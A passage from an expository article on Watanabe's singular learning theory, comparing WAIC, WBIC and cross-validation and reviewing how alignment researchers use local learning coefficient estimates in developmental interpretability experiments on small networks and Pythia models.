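Both temperatures must be constants divided by log n. Watanabe used 1/log n and 1.5/log n, and computed the second average by reweighting the draws for the first. Toru Imai's later version takes the limit as the two temperatures become equal, where the estimate is β² times the posterior variance of nLₙ(w).

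Takio and Suzuki object that Watanabe's estimate depends on the choice of temperatures and that Imai's varies a lot between samples. They propose (WBIC − nT)/log n, which had lower bias and variance in their simulations with a normal model and a Poisson mixture. Both models contained the true distribution, and the advantage can disappear when a model does not. For the model N(a, 1) and the true distribution N(0, 2), their estimate averages about 0.57 at n = 1000 because the training loss also depends on ν, while the two-temperature formula gives the correct value, 0.5.

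Imai's estimate also has a role in a recent link between the two criteria. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, prove that

n E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n) + o(1)

where ν(β) is the singular fluctuation at inverse temperature β, defined as β/2 times the average functional variance there, and o(1) tends to zero. Every term on the right can be estimated from the tempered posterior that WBIC already uses, so a statistician who wants both criteria could halve the sampling. But Imai's estimate of λ has an error of order 1/√log n, and the equation multiplies it by log n. The resulting error in WAIC is of order √(log n)/n, which is larger than the λ/n that separates the generalization loss from L0. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge the lower accuracy and leave numerical experiments to future work.

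### The matrix experiments

Watanabe's 2022 simulation with 8 × 8 matrices, used in the first section to illustrate the failure of AIC, also tests the new criteria. For the model of rank 6, with a true rank of 2, λ is 24, whereas half the parameter count, excluding redundant directions, is 30.

| Estimate of G − L0 | Average | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.117 | – |
| WAIC | 0.118 | 0.049 |
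| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.118 | 0.049 |
| Adjusted cross-validation | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| AIC | 0.150 | 0.062 |

WAIC is right on average, but in a single trial its typical error is two fifths of the quantity it estimates. Adjusted cross-validation reduces this error by a fifth, about as much as a calculation for regular models predicts. The older deviance information criterion (DIC), which evaluates the likelihood at the posterior mean of the parameters, averaged −1.262, although the true value cannot be negative. The posterior mean can be a poor factorization because it averages very different factorizations of the same matrix.

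Watanabe's benchmark for the free energy was nLₙ(ŵ) + λ log n, where λ is known and ŵ is the maximum likelihood parameter. After dividing by n and subtracting the loss of the true distribution, the benchmark was 0.48, WBIC was 0.49 and BIC was 0.64.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark value of 0.48 is itself an approximation of the free energy. It replaces the theorem's w₀ with ŵ, a substitution that Watanabe's 2013 paper warns against in singular models, where maximum likelihood overfits heavily. With w₀ the formula gives 24 × log(200)/200, or 0.64, the same as BIC. The total difference between the two versions stays bounded as n grows, but the difference per observation is not yet negligible at n = 200. The experiment shows that WBIC agrees with one approximation of the free energy, but not how close either is to the true value.

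The truth was realizable here, but the 2013 paper has a test with wrong models, in which a 6 × 6 matrix of rank 3 relates inputs to outputs and the models allow ranks 1 to 6. Ranks 1 and 2 cannot reproduce the truth. Watanabe estimated λ from two temperatures in 100 samples of 500 points:

| Model rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical λ | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
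| Average estimate | 5.50 | 9.93 | 13.44 | 14.69 | 15.74 | 16.53 |

WBIC was lowest for rank 3 in all 100 samples. It was about 3,000 higher for rank 2, so the small models were easy to reject, but only 6.8 higher for rank 4. For ranks 1 and 2, λ is half the number of parameters that remain after removing redundant directions, so these models are wrong but otherwise behave like regular ones. Neither experiment tests a wrong model at a more complicated singularity, which is the case that needs the full theory.

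### Different choices of model and prior

WAIC and WBIC can favor different models because WAIC estimates the generalization loss and WBIC estimates the free energy. The free energy is the total loss from predicting all n points one after another, starting from the prior, so it includes early predictions made when little was known about the parameters. The generalization loss covers only the next point after those n. Its penalty is λ when multiplied by n to put it on the same scale as the free energy, whose penalty is λ log n.

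Suppose the truth is N(0.06, 1), the sample size is 1000, and the candidates are again N(0, 1) and N(a, 1). Estimating the mean removes an excess loss of 0.0018 per point but adds 0.0005 through estimation error, so N(a, 1) predicts better on average and WAIC favours it on average. Over the whole sample, estimating the mean removes a loss of 1.8, which is less than the penalty ½ log n of 3.5, so WBIC favours N(0, 1) on average. If the truth is N(0, 1), WBIC wrongly selects N(a, 1) in about 0.9% of samples at this size, and this rate falls as n grows, while WAIC's rate of 16% does not.

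Singularities lower λ and with it both penalties, which makes oversized models harder to reject. Watanabe regards this as an advantage when no finite model is true, because a larger model can then predict better. To find a true finite model, he recommends Jeffreys' prior, which keeps λ at d/2 or above.

The choice of prior divides the two targets further. In a regular model, the prior changes the average generalization loss only at order 1/n², and minimizing WAIC or the cross-validation loss finds the best prior as n grows. The free energy instead favours whichever prior has the highest density at the maximum likelihood parameter. For a normal model with unknown mean and precision, Watanabe considers a family of priors with one adjustable constant. He finds that the free energy selects 2 and cross-validation selects 4. (With the prior as printed, the second value should be 5.)

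The best prior may also be *improper*, meaning that its integral is infinite. Watanabe (2016), in *Higher Order Analysis of Bayesian Cross Validation in Regular Asymptotic Theory*, points out that the marginal likelihood is then undefined, while WAIC and cross-validation still work. The best prior was improper in a polynomial regression in the 2022 paper, which used 20 data points. Priors chosen by WAIC gave an average generalization error of 0.116, compared with 0.125 for priors chosen by free energy.

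### Influential points and dependent data

WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree for large n but can differ in smaller samples. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, recommend cross-validation. They note that the terms in WAIC's expansion beyond the third order match those of the training fit, so WAIC is too optimistic when these terms matter, as they do with weak priors and influential observations. Their simulations suggest that WAIC is unreliable if any single point's posterior variance exceeds 0.4.

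When cross-validation is computed from one posterior, the weights 1/p(Xᵢ|w) can be so uneven that a few draws dominate. Vehtari and colleagues fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest 20% of the weights and replace them with smoothed values. If the estimated shape of the tail, k̂, exceeds 0.7, they advise refitting without the point in question, using a few larger held-out groups, or choosing a more robust model. A companion paper, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), applies the method to models of 105 protein data sets. The smoothed calculation took less than a minute, whereas exact cross-validation would have taken 125 days, but k̂ exceeded 0.7 for several points.

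Watanabe replies that the better criterion depends on what the statistician wants to predict. In a regression, the inputs may be random, so that future cases bring new inputs, or fixed, so that only the outcomes would change if the study were repeated. Cross-validation estimates the loss only for random inputs, while WAIC is also valid for fixed inputs. The two criteria differ greatly when the data contain a high-leverage point, which has a strong influence on the fit because its input is unusual.

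A linear regression with noise variance 1 and a flat prior supports his view. Suppose one point's own outcome has a weight of 0.9 in its fitted value. For a new outcome at the same input, the right correction to that point's training loss averages 0.47. WAIC adds 0.50 and cross-validation adds 1.30. But if future inputs are random, cross-validation is the right standard and WAIC understates the risk from such points. The variance threshold of 0.4 would flag this point in either case, so exceeding it does not always mean that WAIC is wrong.

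The reply does not apply to time series and other data whose outcomes themselves depend on each other. For such data, WAIC and cross-validation are no longer equivalent, and Watanabe says that general methods are still incomplete. He mentions one partial substitute, leave-future-out cross-validation, which predicts later observations from earlier ones.

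## How alignment researchers use the theory

WBIC needs samples from only one tempered posterior, which makes a local version of it feasible even for neural networks with millions of parameters. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems try to do what people want, use this version to study how structure forms inside a network during training. They call this study *developmental interpretability*. Its main proponents include Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, both at the research organisation Timaeus.

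### From training data to behaviour

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe that most alignment methods work indirectly. Developers fine-tune a network on chosen examples or on human ratings of its answers, rather than writing the behaviour into it by hand. They argue that the training data determine the loss at every setting of the weights, that the geometry of this loss shapes the network's internal structure (the algorithms and representations it uses), and that this structure determines how the network behaves in new situations.

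Two networks can have the same training loss and still compute their answers in different ways, so tests that resemble the training data may not distinguish them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote a similar warning from Watanabe, who wrote in 2024 that the parameters of a singular model have no unique role, so inspecting them does not reveal whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

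The first premise is true by definition, since the loss is an average over the data. The last is hard to dispute, because a network's output depends only on its input and its internal computation. The middle premise is uncertain, because Watanabe's theorems connect geometry with posterior probability, not with the algorithm that a set of weights carries out. Support for it has to come from experiments.

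The theorems do show how learning could go wrong even when the data specify the right behaviour. Suppose a simple solution misses part of the designers' intent, while a complex one captures all of it and has a slightly lower loss. Applying the free energy formula to the region around each solution shows that, up to smaller terms, the posterior favours the simple one as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

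If the coefficients differ by 100 and the losses by 0.001, this lasts until n is about 1.4 million. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values, with their many exceptions, are the complex solution and that some shortcut is the simple one. This is a plausible conjecture about values and networks, but the formula provides no evidence for or against it.

Some critics of the programme expect trial and error to be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers also began by tinkering with steam engines, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures caused fatal accidents. Other critics think nobody can understand large networks as well as safety requires. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, but concede that this level of understanding may be out of reach.

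### The local learning coefficient and its estimator

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is the volume exponent λ computed in a small ball around a local minimum w*, where no parameter in the ball has a lower loss than w*. Halving the tolerated excess loss divides the volume of acceptable parameters by about 2^λ, so specifying a parameter with half the excess loss takes about λ more bits. The LLC stays the same under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

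Edmund Lau, Murfet and colleagues derived an estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They replaced the ball with a penalty on the distance from w*, which gives the tempered posterior

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

where E is the average over this posterior. In other words, it is a WBIC confined to the neighbourhood of w*, minus the total loss at w*, divided by log n. If random disturbances of the weights barely raise the loss, the estimate is low.

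The samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), a noisy version of ordinary training. The sampler starts at w*. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back toward w* and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as a training step. A step size that is too small leads to underestimates because the samples do not spread out enough, and one that is too large makes the sampler unstable.

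### Why a local minimum makes the model wrong

Even if a network can reproduce the true distribution at some parameter, it cannot do so near a local minimum w* that is not global. Every parameter in a small enough ball around w* has at least the loss of w*, which is higher than the loss of a parameter that reproduces the true distribution. The model restricted to the ball is therefore unrealizable. If it is also singular there, relatively finite variance can fail.

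*The Local Learning Coefficient* assumes the condition for this restricted model in its appendices and uses it to prove the local free energy formula. The guarantee for realizable cases covers only global minima, not the other local minima that training may reach. According to the appendices, it is "unclear" whether the assumption is reasonable for real data.

The LLC does not depend on the condition, because the volume exponent exists for any analytic loss. But its link to the posterior can fail when the condition does not hold, as in the earlier example of normal distributions with means on a circle.

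Recent work also makes this assumption. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite Definition 7 of Watanabe's 2018 book, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take their local free energy formula from Theorem 11 of the same book. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, make the assumption separately for each region of parameter space they compare. None of these papers verifies it for a language model.

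### A posterior that switches from five sides to six

Chen and colleagues studied a network small enough to work through by hand. It compresses six input features into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Storing more features than there are hidden dimensions is called *superposition*. The weights assign each feature an arrow in the plane, and at the solutions of interest the arrows' tips form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six features, and a hexagon represents all six.

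| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The coefficient λ is half the number of constrained directions in parameter space. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the function it computes, so the hexagon has 17 constrained directions and λ is 17/2. In the pentagon, the ignored feature's two weights and one bias can also vary within limits without changing the function, which leaves 14 constrained directions and makes λ equal to 7. At both solutions, the loss curves upward in every constrained direction. The argument for regular cases therefore carries over, and relatively finite variance holds near both solutions, although neither reproduces the true distribution.

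If we ignore constant terms, the hexagon has lower free energy once its reduction in total loss, 0.02055n, exceeds its extra complexity penalty, 1.5 log n. At n = 200, the reduction is 4.1 and the penalty is 7.9. At n = 1000, they are 20.6 and 10.4. They are equal near n = 445.

Chen and colleagues' own calculation predicts the switch at about n = 600, and in their samples from the posterior it occurred between 600 and 700. A difference of only 2.7 between the constant terms moves the predicted switch from 445 to 600. The printed losses also omit a factor of one half that appears in the paper's probability model. With this factor and without the constant terms, the predicted switch would be near n = 1,010. The experiment therefore confirms that the posterior moves from the simpler solution to the more accurate one, but it only weakly tests the formula's precision. It also involves only mild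 singularities, where λ is half a count of directions.

### Estimates in larger networks

The best check on the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them and are among the few deep models with known learning coefficients. Lau and his coauthors generated 545 random networks with up to 100 million parameters and created data from each. The estimates tracked the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes, both at the true weights and at weights found by training. However, the truth was realizable by construction, and they tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes.

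λ is unknown for an image classifier, so researchers could compare only relative values of the LLC estimates. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy.

Hoogland and others have followed small transformers, the type of network behind language models, through training. One had two layers and 3 million parameters and was trained for 50,000 steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe such models as learning common word pairs first, then longer phrases, and then more complex patterns such as nested parentheses. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the estimated LLC can detect transitions in this process. That supports using it as a signal that something has changed, but researchers need other methods to find out what.

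Urdshals and colleagues sought an independent check on LLC estimates using Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values and recorded the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. This number increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 over selected checkpoints.

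Both quantities also rise with training time, so any two measures that grow steadily during training might fit about as well. The theoretical prediction is also less precise than the fit. It is about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of parameters and ε the tolerated loss. At ε = 0.5 this equals λ/d, which is at most half a bit, too little to distinguish even two values. So the terms left out of the formula must determine most of the precision a model needs.

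Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the link between geometry and structure more directly. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets and asked it to predict the closing ones. They removed and replaced components' outputs to identify 26 components that carry out the task, a step that used no geometry. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 components at all 154 training checkpoints and compared its changes with changes in each component's causal effect, which is how far the predictions shift when that component's output is set to zero.

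| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature over all directions | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Curvature part of the LLC estimate at high β | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The figures are median partial rank correlations between adjacent checkpoints. The 0.51 is for total curvature, not the LLC, and mostly reflects a trend that all components share. The LLC estimate is more specific to each component, but its correlation falls to 0.09 for the 26 components that perform the task. The high value in the last row is unsurprising, because removing a component amounts to scaling its output to zero. At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates and causal effects ranked the components similarly (a correlation of 0.64), but much less so for brackets in natural text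 (0.16).

### Choosing data to select an algorithm

If data shape structure through geometry, it should be possible to work backwards from a desired structure to the data that produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, attempt this with *susceptibilities*, which measure how a posterior average, such as an LLC estimate, responds when one training example gets slightly more weight. For small changes the response is linear:

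change in structure = χ × change in data weights

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. Applying the pseudo-inverse of χ to a desired change in structure gives the smallest change in the data that produces it, or comes closest.

Their main test uses networks that classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network can therefore reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two counts are equal. Its accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

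When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior prefers the one with the lower λ, however much data there is. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the λ of one rule relative to the other, and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. Networks trained on the original data had a mean accuracy of 0.310 on the omitted strings. Adding strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end raised the λ of the nesting solutions but hardly affected the counting ones. All 100 networks then learned to count, and mean accuracy fell to 0.004.

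A second set of strings was meant to raise the λ of the counting solutions, but it lowered λ for both rules, more for nesting than for counting. Mean accuracy still rose to 0.497, as intended, but by a different mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation to hold.

This is the strongest evidence so far that changes in the LLC can predict which algorithm a network will learn, but there is also a simpler explanation. The first set of strings looks correctly nested until the end, so it rewards counting. In many strings in the second set, a closing parenthesis comes before its opening one, so they reward attention to order. Someone might have chosen the same examples without knowing about λ.

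In another experiment, Wang and Murfet changed the weight of particular tokens in the small two-layer transformer's training text to influence its induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. The circuit barely formed when they ignored the relevant tokens, and it formed sooner when they gave those tokens two or four times the usual weight.

### Objections and replies

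Most of Watanabe's results describe a posterior, whereas networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path through parameter space. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis. They argue that training often resembles the way a posterior changes as the amount of data grows. In the superposition model, the loss falls in sudden steps while the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rises. In transformers trained on regression problems, Liam Carroll and colleagues found that SGD first approached a general solution with a low LLC and later settled on a memorizing solution with a higher one.

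Chen and colleagues conjecture that every such jump in training has a counterpart in the posterior. The converse is false in their experiments, because they never saw SGD make the posterior's jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. SGD moved instead to a variant of the pentagon that has the same λ as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, 0.0618. By the leading terms of the free energy, the posterior should put less weight on this variant than on the hexagon at every sample size.

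Trained weights are also rarely exact minima. If the sampler finds a lower loss nearby, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true λ. Pulling the sampler more strongly toward w* reduces this problem, but pulling too strongly hides the geometry the estimate is supposed to measure. The test on trained linear networks suggests that small departures from a minimum do little harm. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the data with the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. This also makes the truth realizable, so relatively finite variance is no longer in doubt. But the estimate then describes how sensitive the predictions are to the weights, rather than how well the weights fit the data.

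The samples may also leave the region that the theory describes. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the penalty that pulls samples back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the penalty. They instead draw small random displacements directly and check that the predictions stay the same. The theory behind the usual penalty is also incomplete, because Lau and colleagues only conjecture that it gives the same coefficient as restricting the weights to a ball around the trained ones.

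Within the safe region, curvature explains almost the whole estimate. For a quadratic loss with curvatures μᵢ, it equals

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

so a direction counts for nearly ½ if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and for almost nothing if it is well below. Ji and colleagues found that the next correction changed the estimate by only 0.03% in a typical case. One can reply that flat directions are themselves singularities, and that if some directions were exactly flat and the rest clearly curved, half the number of curved ones would be the true λ. But the curvatures in Pythia-1B have no such gap. The estimate kept growing as β increased, when an estimate of a fixed λ should level off.

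The estimates therefore depend heavily on the settings. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, which puts the threshold at a curvature of 10. This may be one reason their estimates are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. They acknowledge that such values are unrealistic and compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings, assuming that the bias does not distort the comparison.

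Even a perfect estimate of λ would not identify the function that a network has learned. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that it is circular to explain networks' preference for simple functions by a preference for low λ, because λ measures what is simple for a particular model. Lau and his coauthors accept the point in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and illustrate it with a one-parameter model:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

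Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. If the true function is f₁, the best parameter is w = 1 and λ is 1/2. If it is f₂, the best parameter is w = 0, where the excess loss grows like w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16, so the lookup table is the simpler function for this model. They hope that real networks are different because their weights act more like program code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but leave this to future work.
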